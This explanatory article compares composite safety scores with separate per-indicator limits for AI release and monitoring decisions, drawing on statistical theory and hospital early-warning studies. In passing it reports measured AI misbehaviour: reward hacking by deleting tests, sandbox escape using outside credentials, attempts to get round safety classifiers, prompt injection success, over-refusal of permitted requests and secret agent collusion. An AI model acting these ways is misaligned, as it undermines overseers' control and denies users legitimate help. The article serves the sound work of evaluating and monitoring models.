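# Combining AI safety indicators into one learned score, compared with a separate limit on each

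## What is being combined, and for what decision?

Before releasing an AI model, a developer measures how often it helps with harmful requests, how often it cheats on tasks, whether it misleads users, and what it could contribute to building a weapon. Each measured quantity that bears on safety is called an indicator. Large developers now collect dozens of indicators and have to turn them into one decision. They can combine all the indicators into a single number, called a composite score, and act when it is too high. Or they can set a separate limit on each indicator and act when any one of them exceeds its limit. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Which method works better depends largely on how unsafe models differ from safe ones, which is what evaluators know least about.

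### Five indicators

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model to do something it should not. Many such attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports a 0.2% chance of a successful injection when the attacker tries once and a 2.0% chance when the attacker tries up to 15 times. The rate also depends heavily on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In a coding test with an attacker tuned to the test scenarios, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

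The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. It is 0.09% for Opus 5 when developers call it directly, and 0.59% for Claude Sonnet 5. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes a test called NESSiE that addresses this problem by passing a model only if it withholds forbidden information and also hands over authorised information on a matching task.

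The reward hacking indicator is the share of tasks in which a model exploits a loophole against the spirit of the task, such as deleting the tests that a program was supposed to pass. A related indicator is the rate at which a model escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. Anthropic tried more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

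An auditor's deception rating is a grade, while the other indicators are counts. For each model, Anthropic runs about 3,200 sessions in which another AI model probes it in a simulated situation. A third model, the judge, scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, including misleading users.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do, whether or not it tends to do it. Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 5 with reduced safety training on a simulated covert influence campaign, and the variant's median scores in two scenarios were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. The fully trained model refused the same task. A model can therefore have a worrying score on a capability test while behaving well on every other indicator.

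Developers mostly publish such results side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, has separate entries for jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. All of them are stand-ins for the harm that people care about. For biological risk, evaluators measure something intermediate, such as whether access to the model shortens the planning of an attack. Nobody tests the risk by carrying out an attack, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in an explainer on evaluations.

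A high value is also good on some indicators and bad on others, because refusing is good when the request is harmful and bad when it is not. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that three refusal benchmarks, combined with their original signs, had an average correlation of −0.18 with one another, so a model that scored high on one tended to score slightly low on another. Reversing the sign of one benchmark was alone enough to improve the composite. In the worked examples below, a higher value is always more worrying.

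### Releasing a model and stopping an action

A company decides whether to release a model only a few times a year. For most of its tests, Anthropic could compare Opus 5 with only three or four earlier Claude models. A bigger problem than the small number of past cases is that their outcomes are mostly unknown, and there are no recorded cases of a released model causing the worst harms.

Anthropic uses judgement when test scores don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds, CB-2, concerns whether a model can replace the rare specialists that a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests for this, but Anthropic decided, partly on other evidence, that Opus 5 was the weaker model and did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that a later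 model did not cross it either, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell how high a score would have changed the decision.

Stopping a single action is a different decision, which a monitor makes many thousands of times. Whenever an AI agent is about to run a command or send an email, the monitor has to allow or block it. In tests, the outcome is also often known. Anthropic exposed its models to prompt injections in 129 simulated browser environments, with ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. This gave 1,290 cases with known outcomes for every configuration. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, the attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time. With two safeguards added, one scanning what the model reads and one blocking dangerous commands, one attempt succeeded.

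Live use gives less clear evidence, since a block doesn't show whether the user meant harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A company with that much traffic can still have people review and label a sample of the blocks, but no comparable sample exists for release decisions.

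### The families of rule

Separate limits are the simplest rule to state. Each indicator *x*ᵢ has a threshold *c*ᵢ, and exceeding any threshold raises an alarm. To set a threshold, an evaluator needs either the range of that indicator's values among safe models or an argument that some level is intolerable. The evaluator doesn't need examples of unsafe models, and different experts can set different limits without consulting each other. Company policies mostly use separate limits for dangerous capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count of capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published policies, and objects that companies chose them ad hoc. A limit is called hard if exceeding it blocks approval regardless of the other indicators.

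A hand-weighted sum multiplies each indicator by a weight that somebody has chosen and adds the results, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, with an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. The indicators have to be on a common scale, and somebody has to justify the weights. Somebody also has to choose the type of average. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) describes an equal-weight index of accuracy, explainability and robustness that lets the user choose the arithmetic, geometric or quadratic mean. Suppose three indicators, for which higher values mean more concern, are at 0.9, 0 and 0. Their arithmetic mean is 0.30, their quadratic mean is 0.52 and their geometric mean is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. The geometric mean is the strictest of the three when high values are good, and the most lenient when high values are bad.

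A learned score takes its weights, or its whole form, from data. The standard version is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a case is unsafe as

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ)).

The expression in brackets is again a weighted sum, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on that sum. But here the weights come from the fitting procedure, which picks those that make the recorded labels, safe or unsafe, most probable. The procedure therefore needs a good number of cases with each label. With twenty indicators and six past models, some set of weights will almost always perfectly separate the models labeled safe from those labeled unsafe, even if the labels were random.

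The labels themselves can be poor. Developers often have a language model do the grading, and Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, compared one such judge with his own labels on 54 outputs. Agreement ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the question, but the judge never matched his label on the few outputs he had marked as risky. This was a tiny pilot, and the reference labels came from one person. But a learned score has to get most of its information about danger from rare cases like these, so errors on them matter more than the overall agreement suggests.

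An evaluator with no labels can fit a latent factor, an unobserved trait inferred from how indicators vary together across models. In the simplest form, each indicator equals the trait times a loading, plus noise: *x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*θ* + *e*ᵢ. Indicators that move together get large loadings. A model's estimated *θ* is its score, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the shared trait is danger. Fitting the factor requires many models measured on the same indicators.

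### Rules that allow compensation

When indicators are summed, good values on some can offset a bad value on another, which decision researchers call compensation. Separate limits don't allow this. Researchers studied the distinction in human choice long before anyone applied it to AI. Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If "good enough" means reaching a minimum on every attribute separately, the rule is noncompensatory, so a low price cannot make up for a car's bad brakes. Lexicographic rules are also noncompensatory. The chooser compares options on the most important attribute and considers the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Conjoint analysis, a market research method, instead learns a compensatory score. It estimates from people's choices how much each feature of a product is worth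 to them, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

Any weighted average with positive weights allows good values on some indicators to compensate for a bad value on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this by constructing a pair of systems. In a version of that construction where higher values are worse, five indicators each have a weight of 0.2. System A has the worst possible value, 1, on the critical indicator and 0 on the other four, so its average is 0.2. System B has 0.3 on all five, so its average is 0.3. The average ranks A as safer. The paper concludes that a score may rank systems that have met the requirements but should not determine whether they meet them. This is reasonable if one dimension is critical and the evaluator knows which.

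### False alarms and detection

Two rates describe a rule's errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe models or actions that the rule flags, and the detection rate is the share of unsafe ones that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, called the ROC curve, which is higher for a better rule. A rule that flags 30% of cases at random will, on average, flag 30% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones, so the curve for random flagging is the diagonal.

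The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless completions a monitor flags, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the true figure were 0.01% and a monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million completions would contain 100 bad ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. About 99% of the alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every bad completion.

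One detection rate and one false-alarm rate for each of two rules are not enough to rank the rules. As coding agents, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%, but Sonnet 5 also failed to help with 8.5% of permitted security requests, against 0.2% for Opus 5. If refusals count as alarms and failures on permitted requests count as false alarms, Sonnet 5 detects slightly more malicious requests but raises many more false alarms. These figures can't show whether it is any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with permitted requests and refused malicious ones least often.

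Developers move along such curves on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 in early testing and claimed that its safeguards were equally robust. If that claim holds, Anthropic has improved the curve itself rather than just moved along it.

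False alarms add up when each indicator has a separate limit. Suppose each of twenty limits flags 5% of safe models, and the indicators are independent. A safe model passes all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the limits together flag 64% of safe models. They would probably catch more unsafe models than a composite score that flags 5% of safe ones, but even flagging 64% of all models at random would catch about 64% of the unsafe ones. A fair comparison first adjusts the limits so that both rules have the same false-alarm rate.

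| Independent limits | Safe models flagged if each limit flags 5% | Rate each limit may have for 5% overall | Limit, in standard deviations above the safe average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.02% | 2.32 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% | 2.57 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 2.80 |

The last column assumes that safe models follow a normal distribution on each indicator. The total false alarm rate is lower when indicators rise and fall together, and it would stay at 5% if all twenty were perfectly correlated.

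### A five-indicator example

The two methods are easy to compare in a small artificial case with five independent indicators. Among safe models, each indicator follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations worse than the average safe model.

To put a real indicator on this scale, an evaluator subtracts the average for safe models and divides by their standard deviation. The over-refusal rates of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared average 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. If all five count as safe, Sonnet 5's rate of 0.59% becomes 1.5. Five models give only rough estimates of the average and standard deviation. A normal distribution also fits these rates poorly, because one with this average and standard deviation would put about a fifth of models below a refusal rate of zero.

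Suppose both rules are set to flag 5% of safe models. The equal-weight sum of the five indicators has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so the composite score raises an alarm above 1.645 × 2.24 = 3.68. The separate limits are 2.32 each. A model with 1.5 on every indicator has a total of 7.5, well above the composite threshold, but breaches none of the separate limits. A model with 3 on one indicator and 0 on the other four breaches one limit, though its total of 3 is below the composite threshold.

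The model with 1.5 everywhere shows a spread failure, which raises many indicators a little. The model with a single 3 shows a concentrated failure, which raises one or a few indicators a lot and leaves the rest normal. How often each rule catches unsafe models depends on which kind of failure is more common. The set-up so far describes only safe models, so the evaluator also has to choose a failure model, an assumed distribution of the indicators when the system is unsafe. Every set of readings then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings if the system is unsafe divided by their probability if it is safe.

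## Why does statistical theory favour a single score?

If an evaluator knew exactly how the indicators vary among safe models and among unsafe ones, no rule could beat raising an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio is high enough. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in 1933. It is the main theoretical argument for a composite score because the likelihood ratio is one number, however many indicators go into it.

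### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A full set of readings *x* has probability (or probability density) *f*₀(*x*) among safe models and *f*₁(*x*) among unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is *L*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*). The evaluator picks a false-alarm rate *α*, say 1%, and flags every model whose readings give *L*(*x*) > *t*, choosing *t* so that the rule flags a share *α* of safe models. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with a false-alarm rate of at most *α* has a higher detection rate.

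A limit on the false-alarm rate restricts which readings a test can flag. Flagging a given set of readings raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) gives an example with only three possible results, which can stand for the results of a safety test.

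| Result | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| b | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| c | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

Suppose the evaluator accepts a false-alarm rate of 35%. The evaluator first flags every model with result c, which has the highest ratio. This detects 50% of unsafe models at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Flagging a random half of the models with result b adds the remaining 15 percentage points of false alarms and detects another 15% of unsafe models, for a total of 65%. Flagging only models with result a, up to the same 35% rate, would detect just 14%. The random choice is necessary because there are only three possible results, and flagging every model with result b would exceed the accepted rate. With continuous indicators, the evaluator can usually adjust the threshold to get exactly the intended rate.

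The proof in Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* compares the likelihood-ratio rule *R* with any competitor *A* that has the same false-alarm rate. Both rules flag some of the same readings, and these make no difference to the comparison. The readings that only *R* flags must have the same total probability among safe models as the readings that only *A* flags, because the two false-alarm rates are equal. But the first group all have ratios above *t*, and the second group all have ratios of *t* or less. With *P*₀ and *P*₁ for probabilities among safe and unsafe models,

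*P*₁(only *R*) ≥ *t* · *P*₀(only *R*) = *t* · *P*₀(only *A*) ≥ *P*₁(only *A*).

So *R* detects at least as many unsafe models as *A*. This also holds if *A* has a lower false-alarm rate than *R*, because the equals sign then becomes "greater than".

Tabri shows that no rule can bring the sum of the false-alarm rate and the share of missed unsafe models below the overlap of the two distributions. The overlap is the smaller of the two probabilities for each result, added up across all results. In the example, it is 20% + 30% + 20% = 70%. Only indicators that separate the two groups more clearly can lower this limit.

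The lemma requires the evaluator to fix *α* before seeing the results. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an epidemiologist who claims a 1% error rate when her result is strong enough for that and a 5% rate when it is weaker. If she would have accepted anything up to 10%, her real false-alarm rate is 10%. The same applies to a developer who looks at a model's score before deciding how strict to be.

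### Why one number is enough

Reducing twenty indicators to one number normally loses information, but the likelihood ratio keeps everything that helps to tell safe models from unsafe ones. For example, each set of readings with a ratio of 10 is ten times as probable among unsafe models as among safe ones, so all such sets together are also ten times as probable. Knowing only that the ratio is 10 is therefore exactly as strong evidence as knowing every reading.

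*Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015) proves more generally that any score that always rises with the likelihood ratio preserves that ratio. The evaluator can therefore use whichever score is most convenient. The logarithm is often easiest because it turns products into sums.

Most composite scores don't have this property. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) points out that an optimal score has to group the possible readings the same way the ratio does. If an average gives the same value to two sets of readings with different ratios, the evaluator can no longer tell which set is stronger evidence. The lemma therefore supports one particular score, not an arbitrary weighted average. The separate readings are still worth keeping, because a developer can't tell which behaviour to fix from even the right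 score alone.

### Computing the ratio

The ratio is easiest to compute when the indicators are independent within each group, meaning among safe models and also among unsafe ones. The probability of a set of readings is then the product of the probabilities of the individual readings, so the log ratios add:

log *L*(*x*) = log *L*₁(*x*₁) + … + log *L*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

Suppose a developer runs five pass-or-fail checks, and 10% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones fail each check. A failed check multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a passed check multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. A model that fails one check and passes four has a ratio of 4 × 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.8, so its results are slightly more typical of safe models. With two failures, the ratio is about 4.7. Under these assumptions, four passes should compensate for a single failure.

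All five checks have the same error rates, so the ratio depends only on how many the model fails. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the same simplification for yes-or-no labels, but notes that a count is not enough when the reports are more detailed. The evaluator must then apply the threshold to the log ratio itself.

For an indicator that follows a normal distribution, suppose the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, the mean is 0 among safe models and the mean is *δ* among unsafe ones. The two densities are proportional to e^(−*x*²/2) and e^(−(*x*−*δ*)²/2). Dividing the second by the first cancels the *x*² terms and leaves

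log *L*(*x*) = *δx* − *δ*²/2.

With several independent indicators, the score is *δ*₁*x*₁ + … + *δ*ₖ*x*ₖ minus a constant. Each indicator's weight is how much higher it is in unsafe models, so indicators that rise by the same amount get the same weight.

Real indicators are usually correlated. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, a table of how much each indicator varies and how closely each pair varies together, and suppose it is the same for safe and unsafe models. With the safe means at zero and the shifts collected in a vector *δ*, the squared terms cancel again:

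log *L*(*x*) = *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x* − ½ *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*.

The best score is still a weighted sum, now with weights *w* = Σ⁻¹*δ*. This sum averages 0 among safe models and *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ* among unsafe ones, and its variance in both groups is also *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*. The averages are therefore *D* = √(*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*) standard deviations apart. If the threshold is *z* standard deviations above the safe average, the detection rate is Φ(*D* − *z*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

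Correlation between indicators can give one of them a negative weight even when unsafe models are worse on it. Suppose two indicators have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and unsafe models are higher by 1 on the first and by 0.2 on the second. The best weights are then 1.2 and −0.4. A safe model with a high second reading will often have a high first reading too, so the score partly discounts a high first reading when the second is also high. Adding the second indicator raises *D*² only from 1 to 1.12. A developer might well give up this small gain to avoid a score that improves when a model behaves worse.

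The evaluator needs to know only the relative sizes of the shifts, because doubling every shift doubles every weight and leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Neyman and Pearson found the same thing for a sample from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, where the sample average is the best score for detecting an upward shift of any size in the mean.

A weighted sum is no longer the best score if unsafe models differ from safe ones in how much they vary. In another of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the mean is known and the question is whether the standard deviation has increased. The best score is the average squared distance from the known mean, so very low readings count as evidence just as very high ones do. They compared it with another single score, the ordinary sample variance, which measures distances from the sample's own average. With five measurements and a 1%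 false-alarm rate, the best score missed 42% of cases in which the standard deviation had doubled, and the variance missed 49%. When the standard deviation had tripled, the best score missed 11% and the variance 17%.

### Learning the ratio from labelled cases

Nobody has formulas for how dozens of safety indicators vary among safe and unsafe models. An evaluator with labelled cases can estimate the ratio without them. Let *π* be the share of all models that are unsafe. By Bayes' rule,

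P(unsafe | *x*) = *πL*(*x*) / (*πL*(*x*) + 1 − *π*).

The right-hand side always rises with *L*(*x*), so ranking models by their probability of being unsafe gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. *Combining several screening tests* likewise concludes that, in cancer screening, the probability of disease given the markers has the highest ROC curve at every point among all ways of combining several markers.

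Logistic regression estimates this probability. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

log [P(unsafe | *x*) / P(safe | *x*)] = log *L*(*x*) + log [*π* / (1 − *π*)],

and logistic regression assumes that the left-hand side is a weighted sum, *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ. When the indicators are normal with a shared covariance matrix, log *L*(*x*) has exactly this form. The fitted weights then approach Σ⁻¹*δ* as the number of labelled cases grows, without the evaluator having to estimate Σ or *δ* separately.

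Maximum likelihood pushes the estimates towards the true probabilities. If a share *q* of the cases with the same readings are unsafe, and the procedure assigns each of them a probability *p* of being unsafe, the average log probability of their labels is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = *q*. With enough cases and a flexible enough formula, the fitted probability therefore approaches the true one for every set of readings. The same applies to a neural network trained on the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the average log probability with its sign reversed.

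The labelled cases don't need to contain a realistic share of unsafe models, because changing that share, *π*, changes only the constant *b*₀. A model with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a 9% probability of being unsafe if 1% of models are unsafe, and a 91% probability if half of them are, but the ranking of models is the same. A developer can therefore train many unsafe models on purpose and use them as examples. The learned ratio will then apply to that kind of unsafe model, which may not resemble the ones that arise by accident.

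A poor fit lowers the detection rate, but it doesn't have to raise the false-alarm rate. Cranmer and colleagues treat learning the score and calibrating it as separate steps. Even if the score approximates the likelihood ratio poorly, the evaluator can score known safe cases and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. This works as long as those cases are typical and there are enough of them to estimate such a small share.

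*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes two detectors, built on this theory, for malicious inputs to models that read both images and text. Their scores are meant to approximate the log likelihood ratio between malicious and benign inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best detection rate only for the exact ratio, so an approximation has to be tested to see how well it works.

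### How much a spread failure favours the sum

The five independent indicators described earlier each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among safe models. Suppose every unsafe model has a spread failure, which raises the mean of each indicator to 1 and leaves the standard deviations unchanged. The log likelihood ratio is then *S* − 2.5, where *S* is the unweighted sum of the five readings, so no rule can outperform a threshold on *S*.

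At a 1% false-alarm rate, the calculation for the sum is:

- The standard deviation of *S* is √5 = 2.24 in both groups, and its mean is 0 among safe models and 5 among unsafe ones.
- The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean, at 2.326 × 2.236 = 5.20.
- That is (5.20 − 5) / 2.236 = 0.09 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, so the sum detects about 46% of unsafe models.

For separate limits it is:

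- Each limit may flag 1 − 0.99^(1/5) = 0.20% of safe models, which puts it at 2.88.
- An unsafe model exceeds a given limit if its reading is 1.88 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, which happens 3.0% of the time.
- It stays below all five limits with probability 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, so the limits detect about 14% of unsafe models.

If the evaluator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the sum detects 72% and the limits detect 39%.

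The reason is easiest to see with two indicators plotted on a graph. Safe models form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), and unsafe models form an identical cloud centred on (1, 1). A limit on the sum flags models above a downward-sloping line at right angles to the line joining the two centres. Separate limits flag models to the right of a vertical line or above a horizontal one, so the models that pass lie in the square corner below and to the left of both lines.

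At a 1% false-alarm rate, the single score flags a model when its two readings add up to more than 3.29, while separate limits flag it when either reading exceeds 2.57. A model with readings of 2.5 and 2.5 passes both separate limits, although those readings are 55 times as probable among unsafe models as among safe ones. A model with readings of 2.7 and −1 exceeds a limit, although its readings are only twice as probable among unsafe models. Separate limits therefore allow some false alarms on weak evidence like this, yet miss much stronger evidence when both readings are just below their limits.

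The gap widens with more indicators, as long as each new one is independent and shifts by the same amount.

| Independent indicators | Detected by the sum at 1% false alarms | Detected by separate limits at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 46% | 14% |
| 10 | 80% | 17% |
| 20 | 98% | 20% |

The results in this table depend heavily on the assumption that the indicators are independent. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of *ρ* and every shift is 1, then *D*² = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). With five indicators and a correlation of 0.5, the sum detects only 15% of unsafe models, compared with 46% when the indicators are independent. Adding more indicators with the same correlation cannot raise this above about 18%, because they mostly repeat the same information. A developer who adds up twenty similar jailbreak tests should therefore expect a much lower detection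 rate than the one in the last row.

The result also depends on the assumption that a failure raises all five indicators. In the earlier example, the model with 1.5 on every indicator has a ratio of e^(7.5 − 2.5) ≈ 148, while the model with 3 on one indicator and 0 on the others has a ratio of only e^(3 − 2.5) ≈ 1.6. The second ratio is low because the assumed failure would have raised the other four indicators too. A failure model in which only one indicator rises would give a much higher ratio.

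### Separate limits are also a single score

A set of separate limits can be written as one number with one threshold. If the indicators are standardised and share a limit *c*, at least one of them exceeds *c* exactly when the largest does. The rule is therefore

raise an alarm if max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) > *c*.

If each indicator *x*ᵢ has its own limit *c*ᵢ, the score is the largest value of *x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, and the alarm sounds when it is above zero. Choosing between a composite score and separate limits therefore means choosing between two functions that reduce the indicators to one number, such as the sum and the maximum. Neither function is best for every kind of failure.

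Statisticians have studied this choice as the problem of combining p-values. For a safety indicator, the p-value is the probability that a safe model would have a reading at least as high, so the largest standardised indicator has the smallest p-value. In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) treat each standard method as a likelihood-ratio test to work out which kind of failure it is best for. Adding up standardised readings is best when the readings are normal and all shift by the same amount. Using only the smallest p-value is exactly optimal for a much stranger case, in which one reading is unusually extreme and the others behave like safe readings that happen to be less extreme than it. They conclude that using only the smallest p-value is very hard to justify in practice.

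That conclusion is too harsh for safety work, because separate limits can perform almost as well as the best rule. When one indicator shifts a lot and we don't know in advance which one it will be, the largest reading provides most of the evidence.

Other functions fall between the sum and the maximum. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which gives more weight to extreme readings than a plain sum does. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags both models from the earlier example, while the sum and the separate limits each flag only one. Fisher's method can't beat the sum when the failure is spread across the indicators as assumed above, but an evaluator who is unsure what form a failure will take may prefer it.

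Theory does rule out some functions. *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) discusses Allan Birnbaum's 1954 result that, for normally distributed indicators among others, a sensible rule must meet a convexity condition: if two sets of readings pass, every set on the straight line between them must pass too. The sum and the maximum meet this condition, but a rule that raises an alarm only when every indicator exceeds its limit does not. With two indicators and limits of 1.28, which give a 1% false-alarm rate, readings of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both pass but (2, 2), halfway between them, does not. Some other rule with the same false-alarm rate therefore detects every possible shift at least as well, and some shifts better.

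Birnbaum also distinguished failures that change every reading in the same way from failures that change one or more of them, according to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007). The second kind is harder to plan for, because the evaluator doesn't know which readings will change. Rose, Cullen and colleagues met this problem in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), when they tried to detect secret cooperation within an unknown subgroup of AI agents. They know of no test that is best for every size of subgroup and strength of signal, and none of the scores they tried was best across all their models and tasks.

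## Where has combining indicators been shown to help?

No rule is best for every kind of failure, so evaluators need cases with known outcomes to choose between rules. Hospitals have far more such cases than AI developers do. Nurses measure the same few vital signs on every patient several times a day, and hospital records show which patients died or went into intensive care soon afterwards.

### A total score or one alarming vital sign

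In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS. A nurse checks six vital signs and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and gives each item 0 points if normal and up to 3 if far from normal. For example, a pulse of 51 to 90 beats per minute gets 0, and a pulse of 131 or more gets 3. The college recommends calling a doctor if the total is 5 or more, or if any single vital sign gets 3, so its guidance combines a composite score with a separate limit on each vital sign.

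*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the separate limits are worth having, using 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. An adverse outcome was a death, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours. At the time, the hospital required staff to call for help only at a total score of 6 or more, so a score of 3 on a single vital sign had no official effect on treatment.

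| Points | Does the guidance call a doctor? | Odds of an adverse outcome, relative to a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Total of 4, including a 3 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Total of 4, without a 3 | No | 0.41 |
| Total of 3, all from one vital sign | Yes | 0.25 |
| Total of 3, without a 3 | No | 0.20 |

Each extra point in the total roughly doubled the risk. Whether any single reading scored 3 made a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. A patient with one reading scored 3 and the rest normal had about a quarter of the odds of a patient with a total of 5, although the guidance treats them alike.

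Using the total alone, the hospital would have called a doctor 220 times a day and detected 93.6% of adverse outcomes. Adding a separate limit on each sign would have raised this to 307 calls a day and 96.3%. The total alone would have required about 74 calls per outcome detected, and the limits would have added nearly 1,000 calls for each additional outcome detected.

The longer rule flags every patient that the total flags and some others, so it was bound to detect more. But the table suggests that the hospital could have used the extra 87 calls better. Patients with a total of 4 and no 3 had higher odds than patients with a lone 3, though this could be chance. A hospital willing to make more calls would probably do better to start with patients whose total is 4.

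Jarvis and colleagues did not test separate limits alone, and their result is mostly evidence against limits set at this level. Of the six vital signs, only a temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total score of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. They suggest setting more extreme limits, perhaps at the level where each sign alone carries the same risk as a total score of 5. Some of the researchers had helped develop NEWS or the score it came from.

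The study may also understate how dangerous a single extreme reading is. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal sign may worry them more than several slightly abnormal ones. If so, early treatment would have prevented some of the bad outcomes that follow extreme readings. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* found that in a respiratory unit, extreme values of a single sign tended to prompt a call more often than several mild abnormalities did.

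### Emergency patients in Oslo

A hospital in Oslo already used more extreme limits. For example, it called an emergency team for an oxygen saturation below 85% or a temperature below 32°C, while NEWS gives 3 points at 91% or 35.0°C. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) compared the hospital's limits with NEWS2, a revised version of NEWS, in 1,586 emergency patients.

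Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For predicting who would need critical care, such as intubation, in the emergency department, the Oslo limits had an AUC of 0.685, and the NEWS2 thresholds had AUCs between 0.673 and 0.688. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, patients who breached an Oslo limit had 3.3 times the odds of needing critical care as those who didn't, and patients who exceeded a NEWS2 threshold had between 2.3 and 2.6 times the odds.

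This is the best result for separate limits among the hospital studies, but the sample was biased in their favour. About half of the patients were in the top emergency category, and staff had used the same limits to help decide which patients to put in it.

NEWS2 predicted death better than the Oslo limits did. A NEWS2 total above 6 flagged 73% of the patients who died and 38% of those who survived, while the Oslo limits flagged 51% and 29%. If the hospital had added random alarms to the Oslo limits until they also flagged 38% of survivors, they would still have flagged only about 57% of the patients who died.

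*Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020) also included a system based on limits, Australia's Between the Flags. Among patients with suspected infection in California and Illinois, NEWS had the highest AUC of the scores tested, both for death and for the combined outcome of death or intensive care. All the scores predicted the combined outcome poorly in patients without suspected infection.

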